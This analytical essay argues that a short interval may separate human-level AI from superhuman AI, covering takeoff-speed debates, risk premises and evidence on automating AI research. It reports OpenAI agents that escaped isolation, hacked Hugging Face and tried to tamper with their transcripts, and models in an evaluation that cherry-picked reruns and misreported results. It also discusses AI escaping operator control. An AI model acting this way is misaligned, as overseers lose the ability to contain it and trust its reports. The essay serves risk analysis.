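# Why a short interval may separate human-level AI posing moderate risks from far more powerful AI posing severe risks

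## The claim and its premises

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly use their own AI systems to build the next ones. Some researchers and forecasters argue that once AI can do all the work of AI research, each new system will help build its successor faster. A few months or years could then separate systems about as good as top human researchers from systems far better than any human expert. Human-level systems would pose moderate risks, meaning harm that existing institutions could contain and recover from. Much stronger systems would pose severe risks, meaning harm that could be irreversible or spread across civilisation. A short interval would leave companies and governments little time to learn from the weaker systems before they had to deal with the stronger ones.

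Such an event is usually called an intelligence explosion, which Chan, Winter and colleagues define in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. (Some economists reserve the term for growth that reaches infinity in finite time, a much stronger idea.) Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, co-wrote the paper with staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, and they call the evidence preliminary. At a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre in Washington, participants reached no consensus on whether AI progress would accelerate or level off, but they broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and worth preparing for (Toner, Beers and colleagues, *When AI Builds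 AI*, 2026).

### The terms

Human-level AI means AI that can do every task in AI research as well as top human researchers, at similar cost. It may be stronger or weaker at other tasks. For instance, it could be poor at handling physical objects.

The condition about cost matters because the cost of running a system limits how many copies a company can run. Chan and colleagues roughly estimate this number for expert-level systems that cost no more to run than today's. OpenAI alone has enough hardware to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per day. On one set of research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would equal a day's work by about 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared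 with the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ.

Far more powerful AI, here called superhuman AI, clearly outperforms the best human experts in most fields of intellectual work. The interval is the calendar time between the arrival of human-level AI and that of superhuman AI.

Two inputs to AI progress come up constantly. Compute is the computing hardware and operations that companies use to train AI, to run it and to test research ideas. Software progress means gains from better algorithms, data and methods on the same hardware. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, joined them in a single quantity, "effective compute":

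effective compute in the largest training run = software quality × operations per dollar × dollars spent

Because the three terms multiply, their growth rates add, and doubling software quality does as much as doubling the budget. A company with a fixed stock of chips can therefore still make progress by improving its software. Software improvements also take effect sooner than hardware improvements. Staff can use an improved AI system for research almost at once, whereas better chips require factories and data centres that take years to build. Most of the argument for a short interval therefore concerns software.

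### The research loop

AI research runs in a loop. A researcher suspects that some change to a model's design, training data or training procedure will make the model better. Engineers write the code for the change, try it on a small scale, and watch for crashes and bugs, while researchers work out what the results mean. Changes that seem to help go into a large training run, which can currently last three months or more. Staff then measure what the new model can do and look for faults. The company puts the finished model to use, often for its own work before any public release (internal deployment), and researchers use it to help find the next idea.

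Toner and colleagues divide the work in this loop into two jobs, which overlap in practice. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas should get compute. Research engineers write and repair code, look for efficiency gains, build simulated environments and assemble datasets. AI was first used mainly for coding, which is part of the engineers' job. By November 2026, according to the *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents were writing and running code, fixing research infrastructure and carrying out experiments. In some projects, AI systems also proposed ideas and tested them. People still set the research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

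An anecdote from the CSET workshop gives a small-scale example of AI helping to develop its successors. An employee of a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to make around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, which are practice settings where a model learns by trial and error. The company meant to use them to train future models. One person could never have built so many alone, so an existing model did a good part of the work.

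Under full automation, which AISI notes is often called recursive self-improvement, the loop would need no human work at any stage. Chan and colleagues describe how better AI systems might act as a larger, quicker and more skilled research workforce, which would produce still better AI systems and so enlarge the workforce again. Engineers have long used computers with better chips to design still better chips, but people did most of the rest of the work, and their number and speed limited the pace. As AI takes over more of the tasks, each software advance speeds up more of the research.

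### The date of arrival and the length of the interval

People often confuse when human-level AI will arrive ("timelines") with how quickly AI will become much more powerful after that ("takeoff speed"). The online textbook chapter *Takeoff* makes the same distinction, separating when transformative AI arrives from whether its capability and impact then grow gradually over years or explosively over days or weeks. One person might expect human-level AI in 2028 followed by a decade of orderly improvement, while another expects it in 2045 and superhuman AI six months later. The second scenario allows more time to prepare for human-level AI but much less time to react once it arrives.

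In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra suspects that this confusion hides most of the remaining disagreement about AI risk. Even people who worry little about catastrophe now often expect "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that matches people at most or all intellectual work) within ten years. Cotra thinks many of them also expect AI to take a very long time to transform the real world, so they disagree with more worried people about takeoff rather than timelines.

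In Davidson's model, when AGI arrives and how fast takeoff goes are distinct questions, but early arrival and fast takeoff tend to go together. If AGI is easy to build, it comes sooner, and getting there from weaker AI takes fewer extra resources. Companies would also still be using only a small part of the world's chips for their largest training run, so they could quickly cover much of the remaining distance by using more of them.

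### From Good to Davidson

The statistician I. J. Good introduced the phrase "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later ones.

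In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky started from Good's paragraph and asked what return a mind gets from reinvesting its thinking in becoming a better thinker. The answer determines whether growth speeds up or peters out, and Yudkowsky treated it as an open problem.

A chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is about how fast a human-level AI might become superintelligent, according to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*. Bostrom expressed the speed as the effort put into improving the system divided by the difficulty of improving it further. He called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries, according to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. By that standard, an interval of eighteen months is moderate. Most people who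 worry about a short interval today have months or a few years in mind.

Paul Christiano proposed a different test in 2018, based on the world economy. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff could therefore involve growth of about 19% a year. Christiano expected weaker AI systems to have transformed the world before the strongest ones appeared. The opposing camp, with Yudkowsky as its best-known member, expected far less warning. The two debated at length, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

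Davidson's 2023 report uses an earlier starting point. It measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of the intellectual tasks in the economy, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority. Davidson acknowledges that 20% is fairly arbitrary, but a few isolated successes such as self-driving cars might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the world.

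### What "short" means depends on the clock

These intervals cover different periods. Bostrom's starts at human-level AI, roughly where Davidson's ends. Davidson's best guesses in 2023 were about three years for AI to go from 20% to 100% of tasks across the economy, about five years for the same span within AI research, and less than one year from AGI to superintelligence. The AI research interval is longer because it starts earlier, as Davidson expected AI to take over AI research before the rest of the economy.

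The term AGI can also cause confusion. Cotra points out that people who forecast AGI within a year or two often mean a weak version of it. Counting from that weak version makes the interval between AGI and superintelligence look long, even if the last part of it takes only months. The definition of human-level AI given above avoids some of this confusion by naming a specific field, AI research, and requiring that AI can do every task in it.

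Definitions of the end point vary as much. Cotra prefers to measure physical technology by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics make in one calendar year. On a classic fast-takeoff view, AI systems become vastly superhuman within months of automating AI research, while physical technology hardly changes. Physical technology then advances by centuries within months, weeks or days, so an observer who tracked only factories would see nothing until very late. Davidson separates "capabilities takeoff" from "impact takeoff" for a similar reason in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post on the wider lessons of the 2023 research. Companies might need about three years to get from AI that could do 20% of the economy's intellectual work to AI that could do all of it, and society might need about ten to put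 well-behaved AI into nearly all of those jobs. The interval that matters for severe risk is the one between levels of capability, because a system can be dangerous without being widely used.

Progress can be continuous and still produce a short interval, if it is fast enough. People sometimes use "fast takeoff" to mean a discontinuity, a jump that skips the levels in between. Davidson gave a probability of about 15% to a takeoff of under a year with continuous progress.

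### The five premises

The case for a short and dangerous interval rests on five premises.

1. Risk is moderate at human level and severe well above it. This premise relates capability to harm and would matter even if progress were slow. Chan and colleagues have in mind biological and cyber attacks, loss of human control over AI systems, and the collapse of the checks that keep any one state, company or branch of government from dominating the others.

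2. AI will be able to do all AI research. "All" includes the scientist's part of the loop, such as choosing among ideas and making sense of odd results, as well as the coding. While any essential task still needs a person, research has to wait for that person.

3. Progress then feeds on itself. Economists who study the question speak of self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps getting faster with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. New ideas usually get harder to find, so this happens only if each improvement adds more research capacity than the next improvement uses up.

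4. Bottlenecks do not stop this before the severe level. Experiments need compute, training needs data, some tasks may resist automation, and long training runs take the time they take. Physical limits must end the acceleration at some point. The premise is that the end comes too late to keep AI below the level at which the risk becomes severe.

5. Safety work, oversight and law do not speed up as much. AI could help with all of them, so the premise concerns relative speed. Chan and colleagues illustrate it with biology, where AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines alike. A virus then copies and spreads itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and inject it into one arm after another.

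If all five premises hold, safeguards must be ready before the interval begins, because they take longer to build than the interval lasts. Chan and colleagues observe that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish. They want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence of benefits and risks comes in, rather than impose every restriction now. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies made a similar request in July 2026, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. They called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. In their letter, they described the companies as close to fully automating that research.

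## Why human-level AI might be a moderate risk and stronger AI a severe one

A short interval matters most if superhuman AI is far more dangerous than human-level AI. That premise could be wrong in two ways. Human-level AI might already be severely dangerous, leaving companies and governments no safe period in which to learn. Or superhuman AI might be about as manageable as other powerful technologies, in which case how soon it arrived would matter much less.

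### What makes a harm severe

Severe harm differs from moderate harm in its scale, in whether people can undo it, and in whether institutions can still respond to it. If a faulty AI agent wipes a day of a bank's records, the bank can restore them from a backup, compensate its customers and answer to its regulator. An engineered pandemic could kill people on every continent, and nobody could undo the deaths. A group that used AI to seize a government might kill no one at first, but the harm would still be severe because the courts, police and voters who normally reverse an abuse of power could no longer do so.

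An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 was moderate in severity. According to Chan and colleagues, the company had set roughly 1,200 internal agents to complete cybersecurity evaluations in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access, hacked the AI company Hugging Face for private information, and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Outside investigators later examined the agents' actions, and OpenAI and Hugging Face worked together on the response.

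That incident depended on more than the agents' skill. They worked in large numbers, found a way onto the internet, and got past Hugging Face's defences. At any level of skill, the danger depends on how many copies run, how fast they work, which tools and accounts they can reach, and how well defenders have prepared. A company can run more copies or give them more access in an afternoon, without training a new model.

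### How danger could rise above human level

The best argument that danger would rise steeply with AI's ability, rather than in proportion to it, is that stronger AI could outmatch the people and institutions that check it. Auditors, security teams, courts and rival armies are roughly as capable as the people they watch or oppose. Chan and colleagues argue that such checks work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. Human-level AI would be within the range of ability that institutions are used to, but superhuman AI would exceed it. A fairly small gain in ability could therefore greatly increase the danger if it took AI past the point where its overseers could keep up, though nobody has measured where that point lies.

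The most familiar severe harms come from dangerous technologies. Human-level AI would mostly let more people do what experts can already do, while superhuman AI could produce a rapid succession of weapons that no expert has prepared for. The risk also depends on what is developed first, since an AI able to help design a pathogen might appear before adequate safeguards against its misuse.

Another risk is losing control of AI. As people stop taking part in AI research, they lose the chances and the expertise to find faults. A misaligned system, one that acts against its developers' intentions, could then "poison" its successors by building the same fault into them. Chan and colleagues also describe networks of AI systems that keep running outside their operators' computers and that people struggle to contain. They say that, at the extreme, humanity could be marginalised or go extinct.

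In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled whether it would. The label seems fair, but astronomers had seven years to measure the asteroid, and a short interval between human-level AI and far more powerful AI might not give researchers that long.

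The last kind of severe harm does not require any fault in the AI. A state with a modest lead in military research might turn it into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, and rivals who saw this coming might threaten or attack first. Within a country, anyone who wants to seize power ordinarily needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. Once AI does their jobs, fewer people can refuse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues for reasons like these that preparation has to cover more than AI alignment. It adds that people cannot always leave such problems for later AI systems to solve.

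### The atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compares AGI to the atomic bomb and superintelligence to the hydrogen bomb in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In 1945, hundreds of bombers dropped thousands of tons of conventional bombs on Tokyo. Later that year, a single atomic bomb did similar damage to Hiroshima. Seven years after that, the hydrogen bomb multiplied the explosive yield about a thousandfold. Aschenbrenner regards the atomic bomb as a more efficient bombing campaign and the hydrogen bomb as a device that could annihilate a country. He likewise sees AGI as a more efficient version of something familiar and superintelligence as something new.

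Military planners replaced atomic bombs with hydrogen bombs without adjusting their policies and war plans to the jump in power, apparently because the seven years between the two weapons gave them too little time to rethink. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner blames much of the Cold War's perversity on this failure to adjust.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak evidence about AI. It supports a steep rise in harm but not a moderate starting point, because the bombing of Hiroshima was already a severe harm. Explosive yield is also a single physical quantity, so engineers can work out roughly what a thousandfold increase will destroy. There is no comparable way to convert an AI system's ability into the harm it can do. The comparison also omits loss of control, since bombs do not choose targets or help design their successors.

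Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear weapons are the wrong model for AI outside the military. For accidents, they prefer the comparison to nuclear power, where the harm fell mostly on the country that ran the plant, public backlash held the industry back, and there was never an arms race. The comparison fits a badly run AI service in one country, but it fits less well for agents that can cross a network into someone else's systems, as OpenAI's agents did.

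Still, the Tokyo raids showed that enough bombers could do what one atomic bomb did. A large quantity of weaker AI might likewise match a stronger system.

### One AI researcher, then millions

Suppose a company has a single AI that equals a top human researcher, works at human speed, has an ordinary employee's access and cannot copy itself. Having this AI is much like having hired one more talented person. It could steal secrets or sabotage a project, but the risk is moderate because employers and police have long experience with insiders who do such things.

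Now the company runs as many copies as its chips allow. Chan and colleagues estimate that number at about 20 million for OpenAI, give or take a factor of ten. They used the method in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), which put OpenAI's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day and converted it into workers in two ways. The first uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, or some 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The second uses the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks that take a person one hour. It used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on these, so an eight-hour day of such work takes 800,000 to 8 million. Aschenbrenner's earlier forecast for 2027 assumed that people think at 100 tokens a minute.

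| Estimate | Tokens generated per day | Tokens per worker per day | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 10 trillion | 500,000 | 20 million |
| Epoch AI, from human thinking speed | 19 trillion | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Epoch AI, from software tasks | 19 trillion | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Aschenbrenner, for 2027 | 24 trillion | 144,000 (working day and night) | about 200 million |

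Epoch AI combined its two methods into a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older approach, which divides the company's computing power by a rough figure for the human brain's, gives only about 100,000. Even that is well above the roughly 10,000 people Epoch AI thinks the leading AI companies employ in total.

These figures assume that the chips do nothing else, such as serving customers, and that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's. Epoch AI puts the cost of an hour's debugging at $1 to $10 for GPT-5 and $50 to $100 for a software engineer. An AI that cost ten times as much to run would still roughly match a person on price, but the same chips would then support 2 million researchers instead of 20 million. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) forecast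 smaller numbers in practice, with each leading company's effective workforce reaching tens and then hundreds of thousands within a year or two.

Twenty million copies would not be 20 million times as dangerous as one. Copies of a single model share its blind spots and may duplicate each other's work. Chan and colleagues allow that even a vast number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. A forecasting contest on the website Metaculus gives a small illustration, which Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports. A team of the ten best AI forecasters came within 0.26 points per question of a team of human professionals, while a team of all 274 AI entrants fell 12.08 points short. (The larger team included many weaker systems, so this is not a clean test of what identical copies could do.)

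Some harmful work is easy to divide among many copies of an AI. A million copies could each search a different program for security flaws or write to a different official. But growing a virus still takes a laboratory, a person to do the physical work and several days, no matter how many copies are giving advice.

In the third stage the copies think faster. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that AI already works at about ten times human speed. A company can make each copy faster by running fewer of them. Aschenbrenner uses a rule from the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt that one copy running k² times faster can replace k³ ordinary copies. With k = 5, a company replaces 125 copies with one that is 25 times faster, so a workforce of 100 million copies at five times human speed becomes 800,000 copies at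 125 times human speed. The total amount of thinking falls to a fifth, but each line of thought finishes much sooner.

That could be a good trade for an attacker. If a security team goes home for ten hours, an AI running at 100 times human speed does 1,000 hours of thinking before they return, about six months of full-time work for a person. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, also cited speed as a reason for alarm in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). He said that research gets faster as AI does more of it, because AI works so much more quickly than people.

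Human-level AI is a moderate risk only under certain conditions. A few thousand copies with narrow access and human monitoring might pose a moderate risk. Tens of millions with open access to the internet would probably pose a greater one, even if no single copy were smarter than a good scientist. Companies will want to run many copies, since the extra research is the reason to build such systems. Some of the severe risk may therefore arrive with human-level AI, and the safest time to learn may be before it is built.

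### Uneven abilities

AI systems improve faster at some tasks than at others. Patel recalls that models in 2023 could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In autumn 2026, an OpenAI system solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. But Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6, released that September, failed some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

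An AI could therefore become severely dangerous before it reached human level in research. For example, a system that was superhuman at breaking into computers but poor at choosing experiments might be able to shut down a country's hospitals, even though it would not be human-level AI by the definition used here.

It is unclear whether uneven progress across fields would give society more warning or less. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI could be superhuman in narrow fields long before it is so in general, which would allow more time to respond. But AI research happens entirely on computers, while much of biology needs laboratory work, so Aschenbrenner fears that the intelligence explosion could come before AI makes extreme biological weapons possible. The world would then miss a smaller disaster, or "warning shot", that might have prompted precautions. Aschenbrenner also expects that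 by the time AI reaches human level at its weakest research skill, it will be far beyond that level at coding, so there would be no stage at which AI is merely human-level.

The premise is more plausible when applied to each field separately. Risk in cybersecurity rises steeply once AI surpasses the people who defend networks, and risk in biology rises once AI surpasses the people who prepare for epidemics, which could happen years earlier or later.

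### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor object to ranking minds by intelligence. They think what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Modern people are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors but vastly more powerful, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they deny that a capable system must become a powerful one, since organisations decide what it can access. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them "as quickly as possible", it would be shut down and redesigned immediately, long before anyone let it run something important.

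They also doubt that AI will far outperform people at many real tasks. Fast calculation helps in chess, but in much of life chance limits how well anyone can do, and they think trained people are already near that limit. In 2025 they made two testable predictions, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Persuasion matters for severe risk because winning over key decision-makers is one way to take power. The two authors argue that existing tests provide little evidence about this ability. In one study, the most AI persuaded people to give up was a £20 bonus, which they donated to charity, and people often make such donations unprompted.

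Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, but narrowly. In the Metaculus contests, the best AI team trailed the professionals by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Similarly, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the institute's own benchmark. If people really are near the limit of forecasting accuracy, AI should stop improving at about this level. A clear win for AI in the next year or two would count against the prediction.

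Aschenbrenner believes that intellect can quickly turn into power. He gives the example of Hernán Cortés, who used better technology and diplomatic cunning to conquer an Aztec empire of several million people with about 500 Spaniards. But Cortés was also helped by many thousands of Indigenous allies and a smallpox epidemic, so his victory doesn't show that cleverness alone would have been enough. It still shows that a small force can win by recruiting others, which an AI with money and good arguments might also do.

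The claim that organisations will hand over power slowly faces several objections. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, cites a 2024 study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year. OpenAI's agents reached the internet without anyone deciding to let them. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although one of the main severe risks is that a state gains a decisive military advantage.

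AI companies also give their systems access to their own code and computers without waiting for the rest of the economy. Narayanan came close to accepting this point in a September 2026 note. He expects people to remain a bottleneck in most work and thinks this keeps them in control. He wrote that full recursive self-improvement can break that balance, and he suggested that regulators target it. He and the people he criticises now largely agree on where the danger would lie, though he still saw no sign that AI companies were close to an intelligence explosion.

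### Diffusion and defences

The danger from an AI system also depends on the defenses other people have. Narayanan and Kapoor think defenders should concentrate on the safeguards attackers have to get past. A model can't reliably separate marketing from fraud when asked for a persuasive email, because the request can look the same in both cases. Email filters, browser protections and staff training stop many frauds whoever or whatever wrote the message. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on screening purchases of materials. Defenders can also use AI. Google, for instance, has added language models to the tools that test open-source software for flaws, so that its engineers can fix the flaws before attackers find them.

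In cybersecurity, the risk could stay roughly steady as AI improves, because attack and defence both happen mostly on computers. In other areas, defences may take longer to build than threats.

The spread of AI to many companies and countries could also protect the balance of power by denying any one of them a monopoly, but it would raise another severe risk by giving dangerous abilities to more people. The protection weakens as AI progress speeds up, because the same lag in time becomes a larger gap in capability. In May 2026, openly available models lagged the best closed ones by about four months, according to research that Chan and colleagues cite. If progress became ten times faster and the lag stayed at four months, the leader would be ahead by more than three years of progress at the earlier pace.

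Slow uptake similarly has both benefits and risks. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) points out that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside AI companies could take far longer to change daily life, because businesses must redesign how they work and governments must develop expertise. That delay would soften the shock to jobs, but it would also leave hospitals, power companies and ministries relying on older defences while a few companies held much stronger AI.

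## How far humans have left the AI research loop

The second premise is that AI will be able to do all AI research, including the parts that depend on a scientist's judgement. By late 2026, AI was doing a large share of the work at the leading companies, but people disagreed about what this meant. Toner and colleagues describe one camp that expects full automation and another that sees a mundane extension of existing software tools. The two camps disagree partly because "AI does the research" can describe very different arrangements.

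### From assistance to full automation

Finding out why a training run has gone wrong can illustrate the difference between assistance, delegation and full automation. With assistance, an engineer investigates and asks an AI system for help with parts of the work, such as writing a script to plot the errors. With delegation, the engineer hands the whole investigation to an AI system, checks on it from time to time, and approves or rejects the repair. With full automation, AI systems notice the fault, trace it, repair it and restart the run without human involvement.

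AI may be able to do all of this before any company lets it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the automation of research and development (R&D) from "R&D automatability". Research is automatable once AI can independently make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost. This is close to the definition of human-level AI given earlier. A company could reach that point and still employ human researchers, because new ways of working spread slowly or regulators require it.

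Conversely, a company in a hurry might let AI take over a step that people still do better, accepting some mistakes in return for speed. The number of people still working in a laboratory is therefore a poor guide to what its AI can do.

AI Futures Project uses a slightly different threshold, the "superhuman AI researcher". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, place it roughly where a company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. People could still be useful at that point, since real companies use both and don't have to choose.

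### What the companies report

The two most commonly cited figures come from Anthropic. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. The other figure is a more direct measure of how far humans have left the loop. The share of R&D work that AI completed autonomously, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. That is a very fast rise, but people were still delegating and supervising that work, and they were more closely involved in the rest.

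Anthropic's models have also improved on the company's internal tests. In May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least specified coding tasks, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic tests how much faster each new model can make some training code run. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and the unreleased Mythos Preview made the code run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Nobody outside the company had audited these figures, and Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

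In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of a human researcher, a figure that eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* examines. Fortune (2026) adds that the number of experiments per researcher in mid-August was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. Several internal teams had stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting because agents handled much of that work. Yet more than half of the agents' successes on tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was a minimal share of the work researchers handed over.

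OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that November, has newer data on what the agents do well and badly. Without human help, they finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. Cost had not held researchers back much, as the heaviest users' agents used $23,000 of computing a day.

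Google's statement is vaguer. Chan and colleagues quote the company as saying it uses AI in almost all work that involves coding, technical design or generating research ideas, though how much depends on the task. That could be true whether AI did a tenth of the company's research or most of it.

### Why more code is not the same as more research

Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If AI wrote 80% of it, people still wrote 1.6 times as much as they used to (8 × 0.2). They would be writing less than before only if AI's share had passed 87.5%. AI's share could therefore have grown mostly through extra code. Some of that will be code nobody would have bothered to write by hand, such as the code for a chart used in one meeting, and some may be longer than necessary. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cautions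 that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain.

The rest of a researcher's job also limits the gain. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of the week coding, and AI does 80% of that coding without using any of the researcher's time. The same work now takes 68% of a week, so the researcher can do about 1.5 times as much. Even if AI did all the coding, the researcher could do only about 1.7 times as much. Time spent checking the code would lower these figures, and AI help with reading or planning would raise them.

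Kwa (2026) reaches a higher estimate from the same eightfold figure. Under standard economic assumptions, all of Kwa's models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output at Anthropic. The calculation also assumes that each line is as good and as concise as code from before 2025, which may well be false. Kwa works at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and notes that others there disagree with the conclusion.

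Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in productivity from its Mythos model. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, uses a stricter measure called "serial labor acceleration". A company has a fourfold acceleration if it would be equally happy to lose all its AI assistance in exchange for having its technical staff work four times as fast, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was giving it a fourfold acceleration.

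OpenAI's figure of 3.1 workdays measures how much agents run, and nobody has shown that research output rises in proportion. The record number of experiments is closer to a measure of output, but eWeek points out that the researchers also had much more compute by then. They would have run more experiments with that compute even without better agents.

Many forecasts use another measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. METR (2026), which produces the best-known estimates, warned in January that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. An agent might need half as many interventions, but its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and each take a person longer to resolve. Some jobs are not worth handing over until the AI succeeds at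 least 98% of the time.

### Tests of research ability

Company figures depend on what staff choose to delegate as well as on what AI can do, so controlled tests are useful. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports early results from InnovationEval, a test that Epoch AI designed to cover a research project from start to finish. Owen and Bye tested whether a model could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the model had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), trains an AI system to teach itself from its mistakes.

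OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of processor time and a strong existing method to improve on. Without internet access, each had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide when to stop.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing method, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared methods after similar training times and excluded gains from outside the task's scope, Sol's share fell to 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

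Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were, because the models had rerun almost identical training runs and benefited from lucky scores. If chance moves scores with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of the same method will score about 1.5 points above a typical run on average. In its working notes, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A person would have to check every result from such a researcher, which removes much of the benefit of using it.

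Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so Owen and Bye could use them to test whether a model can carry out an idea it didn't have to invent. None of the models they tested this way fully reproduced SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding it, without mentioning where the idea came from. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build it but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short of the published result, even though Owen and Bye gave it the paper.

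This test was harder than matching a typical researcher, because SDPO is a published success and many human research projects fail. It also covered only one method in one area. The results still count against the view that AI could already run the whole research loop alone.

In the earlier study *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions, so the agents could not have memorised the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, and those researchers may have favoured their own approach, but they knew the questions well enough to see where an answer fell short.

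AI does better at individual parts of the job. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research, and that in some situations they predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking. One automated system generated its own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. But a system that writes many papers needs only one to pass, while a company has to choose which idea deserves its next large training run.

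Predicting whether an idea will work is only one part of research, so these successes conflict less with the failures than they seem to. InnovationEval also required a new idea, working code and an honest account of whether the idea had helped. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents could do the engineering, but their finished research did not satisfy the experts.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

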